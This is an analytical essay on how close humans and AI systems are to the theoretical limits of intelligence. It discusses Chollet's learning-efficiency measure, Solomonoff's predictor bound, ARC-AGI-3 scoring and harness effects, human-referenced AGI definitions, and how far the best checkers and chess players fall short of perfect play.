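The comparison shows that physics allows thinking machines much larger and faster than brains, but not that anyone knows what to run on them. A data centre running Levin search would still be useless at most things. More hardware doesn't guarantee more intelligence among animals either, since a sperm whale's brain weighs over five times as much as ours. Legg's data centre uses ten million times as much power as a brain, so the table doesn't show that brains use their 20 watts inefficiently. No machine, however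 powerful, can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses or at guessing coin tosses.

### Ceilings that may come sooner

Progress could stop well short of any limit in the laws of physics. Ord considers what might happen if AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. He lists several ceilings on this process:

- *Intelligence itself.* Even an optimal reasoner needs experiments and can't predict everything.
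- *Resources.* Our solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- *Hardware.* The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer.
- *Algorithms.* The best possible neural network may be far worse than some other design running on the same machine.
- *Training data.* Much of what people know isn't written down anywhere.
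- *The starting point.* The first system in the series may have flaws that stop the process early.

Some of these ceilings could move. For instance, a new type of chip would remove a limit that applied only to silicon. If a ceiling stops such a process below the limits of intelligence itself, the result could be much less capable than a machine at those limits, and two such processes could end at different levels. Ord points out that people often assume the process would end only at those limits, and then treat the result as a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine.

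Ord also argues that each round of improvement probably has a minimum length. If the first round took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. But if no round can take less than a month, only five are complete by the end of the second year. If each round multiplies capability by the same factor, capability then grows exponentially until the system nears a ceiling.

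Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, training a better model takes months, and developing a new method of making chips can take decades. Ord thinks the quickest kinds of improvement would soon run out if the slower ones didn't keep up.

### Measuring the distance to a limit

We can't tell from any of these limits how far below it people are on a given task. People are at the limit when guessing coin tosses but very far below it when multiplying large numbers in their heads. An average over all computable environments, such as the one AIXI maximises, can't distinguish these two cases.

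The choice of measure also affects how large a gap looks. Ord compares the percentage of tasks that a system gets right with the average time between its mistakes. If a worker improves from 99% to 99.9%, her success rate rises by less than one percentage point, but she goes ten times as long between mistakes. The remaining gap between 99.9% and 100% is a tenth of a percentage point by the first measure but infinite by the second, because a worker who gets every task right never makes a mistake.

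To measure the gap on a particular task, we need the best result so far and a proven limit on how good any result could be. For the Swedish tour, Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long in March 2003. By June, others had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528, so his was at most 69 units too long, or less than 0.01%. In May 2004 they raised the proven minimum to 855,597, which proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest possible. We couldn't have learned this from the limits of logic and physics, because the shortest route depends on where the 24,978 places are.

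## Learning efficiency and the claim that humans are near the limit

Helsgaun's route could be compared with the best possible one because mathematicians had proved what the best was. AI researcher François Chollet, whose definition Goldfeder and colleagues consider closest to their own, thinks learning also has a best possible result. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that intelligence is the efficiency of learning, and that skill at any one task is poor evidence of it.

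His reason is that developers can give a system skill by writing their own knowledge into it or training it on unlimited data. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat human players at first, but they could beat it after a few days' practice. According to *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), the program had needed 45,000 years of game time to reach that level, whereas a human professional has spent less than ten years on the game. Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people, because nobody is born knowing chess. A strong player must have been good at learning it and could probably have learned other things, whereas a chess program may owe its skill to the intelligence of its programmers.

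### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as a ratio. In simplified form, each task contributes:

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

A system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a *scope*, the set of tasks under consideration. The full formula also covers the different courses of training that a system might go through, and gives no credit for those in which it fails to reach the required skill. The quantities are:

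- *Value* is how much the examiner cares about the task. Someone measuring human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks that don't matter to people.
- *Skill* is the level of performance that the examiner counts as good enough.
- *Priors* are the share of the shortest good solution that the system already has when training starts.
- *Experience* is the relevant information that the system receives during training, divided by the length of that solution. Information counts again if the learner failed to take it in the first time.
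- *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution that the learner couldn't get by combining what it started with and the shortest program that does perfectly in practice. It runs from 0 to 1.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 from the false one. The shortest rule left out the positions of the first two points, which the learner needed to label the third.

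Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain card game well enough is 1,000 bits long. Anna and Ben already know 200 of those bits from other games, and they practise on the same hands. Another 500 of the 1,000 bits cover situations that neither their starting knowledge nor the simplest way of playing the practice hands would prepare them for. Anna takes in the missing 800 bits the first time she meets them. Ben keeps forgetting, so he has to take in 1,800 bits before he plays as well as she does. A computer program plays equally well, but its developers wrote in 900 of the bits. Value and skill are 1 for all three.

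| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The program | 0.9 | 0.1 | At most 0.1 | At most 0.1 |

Anna is twice as intelligent as Ben by this measure, at least for this game. The program comes last because it started with nine-tenths of the solution, which left it very little to work out.

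Nobody can do this calculation for a real learner, because the lengths are Kolmogorov complexities, which can't be computed. For practical comparisons, Chollet recommends choosing systems with the same scope and similar priors, setting a level of skill that all of them can reach, and seeing which needs the least experience to reach it. He adds that one could measure computation, time, energy or risk instead. He doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one. Unlike the Legg-Hutter score, his definition isn't meant to cover every computable environment. Chollet thinks that tasks relevant to humans are the only scope we can meaningfully assess at present.

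### Making the ball rounder

The 2019 paper called intelligence "in a way, a conversion rate" between information and the ability to handle new situations. In a later social media post, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet added that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and that people wrongly imagine it as an unbounded quantity, like height. He compared increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, with only marginal improvement possible once the ball is nearly spherical. Chollet treats speed, working memory and perfect recall as separate advantages of machines, most of which people can also get from external tools.

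Chollet probably wrote the post in early 2026, since Towell called it recent in a reply dated 10 April, apparently of that year. Towell also attributes to Chollet the view that humans are already close to the bound, though the lines Towell quotes don't include that claim. Chollet was less committed to it in his 2019 paper, where he counted memory as part of intelligence and saw no *a priori* reason to assume that human efficiency was an upper bound.

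A good argument for some bound is that nobody can get more information out of data than the data contain. Suppose someone picks a number from 1 to 1,024 at random, and you try to find it with yes-or-no questions. The best questions halve the remaining numbers, so you need at least ten on average. If you usually need eleven, you can save only one question on average, and even a far more intelligent mind would still need ten. Anna also has no room to improve if she ends up with the 1,000-bit program, because she started with 200 bits and had to acquire the other 800.

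The evidence that humans are near the limit is how much they learn from very little. Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a set of coloured-grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver sees about three examples of a transformation and has to apply it to a new grid. A typical person can solve most of them without training. Chollet's explanation starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that every learner has to make assumptions. Humans are born with useful ones, such as that objects don't suddenly vanish and that some things have goals. Since evolution fitted these assumptions to our world, a different learner might not gain much by changing them.

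The claim that humans are near the limit of learning efficiency is compatible with the continuum above human level that Genewein and colleagues describe. Many copies of a good researcher could run more experiments than a single researcher could, even if none of them learned more from each experiment.

### The best possible predictor

Theorists know one bound of this kind exactly. It applies to an ideal predictor that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. Given a sequence of bits, the predictor estimates the probability that the next one will be a 1. It weighs every computable source of the sequence as AIXI does, but it predicts without acting.

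In 1978 Solomonoff published a proof that limits its total error. At each step, the error is the difference between the predictor's probability and the true one. If the true chance of a 1 is 0.9 and the predictor says 0.6, the squared error is 0.09. The expected sum of the squared errors, over an endless sequence, satisfies:

total squared error ≤ (ln 2)/2 × *K*

Here *K* is the Kolmogorov complexity of the true source, and (ln 2)/2 is about 0.347. For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347. An error of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so the expected number of errors that large is at most 1,386, even if the sequence never ends.

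The reason for a limit is easiest to see when the source involves no chance. The weights of the possible sources add up to at most 1, and the true source has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, since each of its 1,000 bits of complexity halves its weight. The predictor makes a mistake when it gives the correct next bit a probability of half or less. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, which belonged to sources that would have produced the other bit. The true source never loses any weight, so the total can't fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the predictor can make at most 1,000 mistakes.

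This supports Chollet's claim that improvement eventually becomes marginal, since a predictor that has learned the source has almost nothing left to gain. But it doesn't show how close humans are to the limit. To compare a person with the bound, we would need the complexity of what they are learning, and nobody can calculate that for Finnish or a new boss's habits. The complexity also depends on the reference machine, and changing the machine could add 1,000 bits, which would raise the bound by 347.

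The bound also caps the ideal predictor's errors without setting a minimum for anyone else's. Someone who already knows the source makes no errors. People start life with useful assumptions, so they might beat the ideal predictor on some sequences and do much worse on others. We would have to test them on both kinds to know, and then decide how much each kind matters.

### Speed and memory affect the ratio

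Solomonoff's predictor also has the advantage of unlimited computing, which no real learner has. Encryption shows how much difference this makes. With a standard cipher that uses a 128-bit key, two 16-character blocks of text and their encrypted versions almost certainly determine the key. A learner with unlimited computing could find the key from them and read every later message that uses it. A real learner can't, because the best published methods are hardly better than trying all the keys, which would take about ten trillion years at 10¹⁸ keys a second.

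A faster learner can therefore sometimes get more out of the same data, which is what the conversion ratio is supposed to measure. Most lessons aren't ciphers, and nobody knows how much people miss in everyday data for lack of computing. Still, neither speed nor memory can be a wholly separate advantage. Ben did worse than Anna only because he forgot things and had to relearn them. With good notes that he could search quickly, he might have matched her.

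Towell argues that a notebook can store information, but a person can still think about only about seven items at a time. He says people will therefore miss a pattern involving 500 variables at once if no group of seven shows any trace of it. His example is AlphaFold, since a protein's shape depends on thousands of parts that all affect one another.

This claim is too strong. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of 500 switches are up. Seeing only seven of the switches doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is on, but you can work down the full list and track only whether the number of up switches so far is odd or even. Even if only some of the switches matter and you don't know which, you can find them with pen and paper by a standard method, given somewhat more than 500 examples. AlphaFold isn't a good example of efficient learning either, because it trained on a very large collection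 of known protein structures.

Towell's remaining point is that someone has to think of counting odd and even before she can test it. A mind that could see all 500 switches at once might notice regularities that we would never think to look for. Deutsch would say that we could add the missing memory. Perhaps we could, but then the improved mind would be the one near the bound. Nobody has shown how many ideas people miss in this way, so the argument gives a reason to doubt that humans are near the limit but doesn't show how far below it they are.

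A learner can also be close to the bound on some tasks and far from it on others. Chollet's 2019 paper notes that people are excellent at navigating and packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three, and practically unable to do either in four. Towell says that the ball is round only in the directions evolution tested. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who expect AI to be strong and weak in unfamiliar places, would presumably say the same of any mind. Chollet's definition already requires a scope, so the claim that humans are near the limit needs one too. The claim is most plausible for simple problems about objects, space and other people's intentions, and much less plausible for four-dimensional geometry.

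### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which in March 2026 released a benchmark to compare the learning efficiency of people and AI systems. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on its previous competition, the foundation had hoped that this would be the first such formal comparison. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes each test as a small video game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and how to win. The games have at least six levels, avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and take a person up to about 20 minutes. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use for their own tests, and 55 private ones for a competition.

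The foundation measures efficiency by the number of actions a player takes to complete a level. This penalises blind search, because every guess counts as an action. Reasoning between moves does not count, so an AI system may reason for any length of time. The organisers set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

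*VISTA* (2026) gives the scoring rule for a completed level:

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 40 actions, an AI system that takes 40 scores 100%. One that takes 80 scores 25%, a penalty that *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also points out. One that takes 20 would score 400%, but scores are capped at 115%. A system reaches that cap with just 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so the score doesn't measure further improvement.

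The extra 15% can only make up for weaker play elsewhere in the same game. Later levels weigh more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the system completed. Take a simplified game of three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3. A system that reaches the cap on the first two levels and needs 10% more actions than the baseline on the third scores 98.8%, compared with 91.3% without the bonus. If it had beaten the baseline on all three, it would have scored 100%, whether it used 90% of the human actions or 10%. A perfect score therefore means that the system is roughly at least as efficient as a typical successful player, but doesn't measure how much better it might be.

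### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When the benchmark was released, the best AI system was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% according to the revised version of *ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

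The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses with different amounts of reasoning.

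| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A fair comparison between two models uses the same harness for both. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports, including TNW's own, that set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because only the lower figure came from the standard harness. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard. After Astra's release, Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claimed 99.95% for Opus 5. That is the vendor's own result, so it is weaker evidence than a score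 the organisers measured.

These results make it harder to treat memory as separate from learning efficiency. Astra did much better with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The main difference was what it could remember of its earlier thinking, and that was enough to raise its score for learning new games from mediocre to nearly perfect. Human players also keep their memories between moves, so the Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people, while the standard harness is fairer for comparing models.

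The score has a ceiling, so action counts are more informative for comparing Astra with people. With maximum reasoning in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to still distinguish people from AI even after AI systems could complete the games. It found instead that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game.

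The AI's advantage in learning may be larger than the difference in total actions, because every player needs some actions to carry out the solution. Suppose a level takes at least 20 actions even for someone who already knows the solution, and the typical person uses 60 while the AI uses 29. The AI uses 52% fewer actions overall, but about 78% fewer to work out what to do (9 compared with 40).

Typical people are not at the limit of action efficiency on these games, since Astra achieves the same result with half the actions. This is the most direct evidence so far against the view that humans are nearly optimal learners. However, the baseline describes ordinary first-time players, and the quickest of them may have matched Astra. Chollet could also argue that a factor of two is marginal compared with the thousands of years of extra practice that OpenAI Five needed.

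A more serious difficulty is that counting actions measures only the experience in Chollet's formula, not the priors. Human players have years of everyday experience, and often years of playing video games, while Astra's training may have included many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a warning sign from the earlier benchmarks, where Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours for ARC's number codes without being told them. The designers tried to make every new game different from the others and from existing video games. They checked, for example, whether a single program that solved two of the games could be less than half as long as two separate solutions. These precautions make memorisation harder, but they don't measure how much a model already knew.

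Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. If efficiency were measured in money instead of actions, people would be far ahead. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

To measure how close Astra or anyone else is to the bound, we would need to know the fewest actions a first-time player could need. A computer might find the shortest solution to each level, but a new player must also use some actions to discover the rules. How many she needs depends on which rules she considers likely before she starts, so the bound has no definite value, even in a small video game, until someone specifies what the player already knows.

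## Human performance as the top of the scale

The best possible performance is hard to determine, even in a small video game, so most definitions of AGI compare machines with people instead. This makes the definitions much easier to apply. But the result depends on which people the examiner chooses, and many such tests can't distinguish a machine slightly better than people from one that is far better.

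### Levels based on percentiles

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and six others, grades AI systems by how they compare with people at the same task. Morris (2024), in *Levels of AGI*, explains that the framework classifies performance, generality and autonomy. Its levels of performance are:

| Level | Name | Performance |
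|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | |
| 1 | Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than every human |

The framework also classifies each system as either narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces some of its examples, including the chess program Stockfish, which is superhuman but narrow. Deep Blue is only a virtuoso, even though it beat the world champion in 1997, perhaps because it lost one game of the match. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), general systems such as ChatGPT had reached only level 1 as of 2024. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that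 Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to the choice between "narrow" and "general" and propose five levels of generality instead.

The score needed to reach the top level, unlike the others, tends to rise with the number of people tested. Suppose that skilled adults' scores on some test follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Level 2 then starts at 100, level 3 at 119 and level 4 at 135, however many people take the test. The best score, however, would be about 149 on average among a thousand people and about 173 among a million. A machine that scores 160 would probably beat everyone in a sample of a thousand but lose to dozens of people in a population of a million.

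Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) mention this difficulty in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later paper from Google DeepMind. They propose testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition, and measuring what percentage of a human sample each system beats. They consider requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but note that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. They say that even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further study, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

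### Ten domains and one score

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of mental test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces their choice of domains to a list of 16 human abilities, from which they dropped six physical or sensory ones. Each of the ten domains contributes up to 10% to a system's AGI score.

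| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list and reverse it | 2% | 4% |
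| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier that day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores for only these two models. The 57% therefore applies to GPT-5 as of October 2025, not to newer systems.

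A score of 100% represents a person who has mastered all ten domains, which is more than a degree requires. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect a system to match the combined knowledge of all educated people, and they exclude specialised professional skills. A system also earns no extra credit for exceeding the human standard. GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics, so the models that found a faster method for 3-SAT a year later could not have scored higher in that domain. Fast and accurate arithmetic is worth 1%, whether the system is slightly faster than a person or a billion times faster.

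### What caps and averages hide

Three hypothetical systems show how much a single score can leave out. Each takes four tests on which a well-educated adult scores 100. To calculate a capped average, the examiner counts any score above 100 as 100.

| System | Reasoning | Mathematics | Memory | Vision | Capped average | Uncapped average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
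| B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| C | 100 | 900 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 275 |

Systems A, B and C have the same capped average. A is somewhat worse than the adult at everything, while B matches the adult except that it can't remember anything. C is like B but nine times as good at mathematics. Removing the cap reveals C's strength, but C then appears almost three times as capable as the adult, even though it would forget a customer's name by the next day. The cap stops a huge strength in one domain from outweighing failures in the others, but it also hides how large the strength is.

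Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% overall but 0% for storing memories, and would then suffer from a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the results for each domain along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes averages that penalise weak domains. For two domains with scores of 100 and 25, the ordinary average is 62.5, the geometric mean (the square root of 100 × 25) is 50, and the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals) is 40. Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the table, and gets a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of practically zero. Averaging over a range of such means gives 24%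 for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

The geometric mean is a good warning that a system lacks some ability, but a poor estimate of how capable the system is. Any zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. Making that number a thousand times smaller would halve the 16%. Raising the memory storage score to 30% would add only three points to the ordinary average but would lift the geometric mean to about 55%.

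Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure how many standard deviations a model is above or below the human average on each task. In their worked example, they cap this score at three standard deviations above the average, which they admit is a "somewhat arbitrary ceiling". Without a cap, one result far above human level could outweigh all the others. On a task that no human can do, every person scores zero, so the standard deviation is zero and the model's score is undefined.

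A test can also have its own ceiling. Morris and colleagues use a human average of 6.24 out of 15 for the AIME mathematics competition, with a standard deviation of 3.5. A perfect score is therefore only 2.5 standard deviations above average, short of their limit of three. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25, so a better model could beat it by less than one question.

### Which humans?

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and equate this with level 2 of the DeepMind framework. But level 2 requires the median performance of *skilled* adults, which can be much higher than that of all adults. For example, the median concert pianist plays a Chopin nocturne well, while the median adult can't play it.

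Burnell and colleagues suggest comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. They argue that many real situations require abilities that people develop fully only as adults, usually with the help of formal education. They also consider systems that score above this group's median in all ten faculties, which few people do. If the scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, one adult in eleven is above the median in all ten. With no correlation, it would be one in 1,024.

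Some definitions of AGI set a much higher standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one that requires AI to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes in its survey a definition that requires AI to be better than "the smartest humans" at every cognitive skill. Nobody is a leading surgeon, lawyer and mathematician all at once, so these definitions compare a machine with a composite of many people. Two forecasters may disagree about when AGI will arrive only because they are comparing AI with different people.

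The choice of human comparison group also affects how the same results look. In a calculation meant only to illustrate their method, Morris and colleagues place Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on AIME and 1.02 below it on the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles. They describe the AIME average as an expert one, so against ordinary adults the model's lead in mathematics would presumably be much larger, as would the gap between its two scores.

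An organisation is harder still to use as a standard, because its staff divide the work. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms, calls an AI "supercompetent" if it beats every human in every productive domain. It calls an AI "minimal AGI" if its abilities lie within the range of averages that a firm staffed only by humans could reach. For example, if a lawyer scores 9 for law and 1 for accounting, and an accountant scores the reverse, a firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both. No mixture of the two averages 7 in both, so an AI with those scores is outside the firm's range. But a client who could consult both people would get better legal advice from the lawyer and better accounts from the accountant than from the AI, so average ability understates what a well-organised firm can do.

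### Ten thousand experts and ten years

Genewein and colleagues use the term *artificial superintelligence* (ASI) only for systems that outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. This excludes systems that are superhuman in a single domain, such as AlphaFold. They write that a system that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably be superintelligent in some sense, but would fall between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

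To make their standard more concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of expert-level people working together on one problem for ten years. The group is well coordinated and may use only the technology and other products of human culture available in 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform the group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. For a group of 20,000, the system would have at most a year to surpass 200,000 person-years of expert work.

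The 2010 limit on tools exists because people with better tools can solve harder problems, so a standard based on human performance keeps rising. If people could use any tool, they could in principle match a superintelligent machine at any task by building such a machine and asking it for the answer. By definition, no machine could then be superhuman, however much better it was than the people who built it.

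Genewein and colleagues think the group couldn't build an ASI first with 2010 technology and ten years. AI in 2020 was still nowhere near superintelligent, which supports their view. But nobody can run the test, because nobody can assemble such a group or make its members forget what they have learned since 2010. At best, an examiner could look for problems on which large research fields made little progress in a decade and see whether an AI solves them. Even if it did, a better-coordinated field might have solved them too.

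The report also considers a test it calls "human obsolescence", which a system passes if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. In chess, for example, people could still improve on the machines' play in 2005, when two amateurs working with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed players any help they liked. If nobody can improve on an engine's play today, the engine passes the test for chess.

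This test avoids the problem of better tools because the humans may use the system itself. If they build something better with its help, they have added to its performance and the system fails. Genewein and colleagues still prefer the test with the experts, partly because human obsolescence may be much harder to reach. They also worry that the name could be misunderstood, since people would still have to direct the system towards results they find useful even if they could no longer improve its reasoning.

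Passing the test doesn't always require much intelligence, either. A program that plays perfect noughts and crosses passes the test for that game, because nobody can improve on perfect play. The test is demanding only when the tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, so its result depends on which tasks it includes.

Tools also complicate comparisons between a person and a machine. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system with its built-in tools, and giving human participants the same tools that the system is likely to use. They admit that this can spoil a test. A question about the date of a battle, for example, no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is. A company should allow the search if it wants to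 know whether the system can do a job, but a psychologist should not allow it when studying memory.

### For and against the human standard

The best argument for comparing machines with people is that the comparison is feasible. Psychologists have spent over a century designing tests and collecting typical scores, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues highly for building on this work and for specifying whom it compares machines with. By contrast, nobody can calculate how close a system is to AIXI. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe humans as the only existing example of general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would add apes, but few people would dispute that humans qualify.

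Human comparisons also answer practical questions. An employer who wants to automate office work cares whether a system can do what the staff do, and a gap in its memory or planning matters because the work relies on those abilities. Burnell and colleagues expect each of their ten faculties to matter for some real tasks, but say that researchers have yet to establish how. Test scores that predict how well a person will do a job may not predict how well a machine will do it. For example, a machine may have memorised the tax code without learning to apply it, which would be unusual for a person.

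Goldfeder and colleagues object that the human standard is circular, since people define generality by what humans can do and then treat humans as the model of it. This is a good objection to the claim that a machine with human abilities could solve any problem. It is a weaker objection to asking only whether a machine can do what people do, because that question makes sense even if humans are highly specialised. Goldfeder and colleagues also consider human ability too narrow a goal for AI. Burnell and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They note that some AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings with lasers, and that later versions of their list will have to include such abilities.

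The human standard fails to measure ability above our own because of how people usually keep score. James Watt compared steam engines with horses, and engineers still measure power in horsepower, although nobody thinks a horse is as powerful as an engine can get. The unit works because an engine can have a thousand horsepower. If Watt had instead reported the percentage of horses that each engine could outpull, a tractor and a Moon rocket would both score 100%.

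## How far the best humans fall short of what is possible

In games, a rating or handicap measures how much stronger one player is than another, not only who wins. For a few games, researchers have also worked out the result of perfect play, so it is easiest to see there how far the best human players are from the limit.

### Noughts and crosses, and checkers

Noughts and crosses has 5,478 possible positions, or 765 if we count rotated and mirrored boards as the same. A player can avoid losing by following a short list of rules, such as completing a line when she can, blocking her opponent's line when she can't, and taking the centre early. Every game is a draw when both sides play correctly, so the best human and the best machine both play as well as is theoretically possible.

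Checkers, or draughts on an 8 by 8 board, has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced a proof that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, after computations that began in 1989. They built a table of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, working backwards from finished games. Then they searched forwards from the start until every line they needed reached the table. They could skip most positions because proving that a player can at least draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

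The best human came very close to this limit. Marion Tinsley, who was world champion for much of the period from 1955 to 1991, reportedly lost only seven serious games in 45 years. Two of those losses were to Schaeffer's program Chinook in a 1992 match, which Tinsley won four games to two with 33 draws. They drew all six games of a second match in 1994 before Tinsley withdrew because of illness. Across the two matches, he lost two of 45 games to a program that was probably already stronger than any other human. His draws don't prove that he played perfectly, since Chinook wasn't yet perfect and may have missed some of his mistakes.

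### Chess

The difference between two chess players' ratings predicts the result of their games. If one player is rated *d* points higher, her expected share of the points is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 200 rating points gives about 76%. Carlsen's peak of 2,882, in 2014, is the highest rating any human has reached. The best engines are rated around 3,650 on lists that enthusiasts compile from games between engines.

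If both ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen at his peak would score about 1.2% against such an engine, or one draw and 41 losses in every 42 games. But the ratings come from separate pools of players, and ratings depend only on results within a pool. Adding 100 points to every engine's rating would change no prediction about games between engines. Nobody doubts that engines are stronger, but the top ones now play very few serious games against people, so the gap of 768 points could easily be wrong by a hundred or more.

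Handicaps avoid this problem because they compare people and engines directly. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that when computers first beat the human champion in 1997, the human could have won by starting a pawn ahead. He says the engines' lead has since grown to about 2.4 pawns, and concludes that the best humans are at least that far below optimal play. He adds that a 3-pawn handicap is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster.

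However, the size of the handicap a chess engine can give a person reflects how well it exploits human mistakes as well as how close it is to perfect play. A player who starts without her queen is almost certainly in a lost position, and knowing perfect play won't help her choose between losing moves. To win anyway, she needs to know which positions people find confusing.

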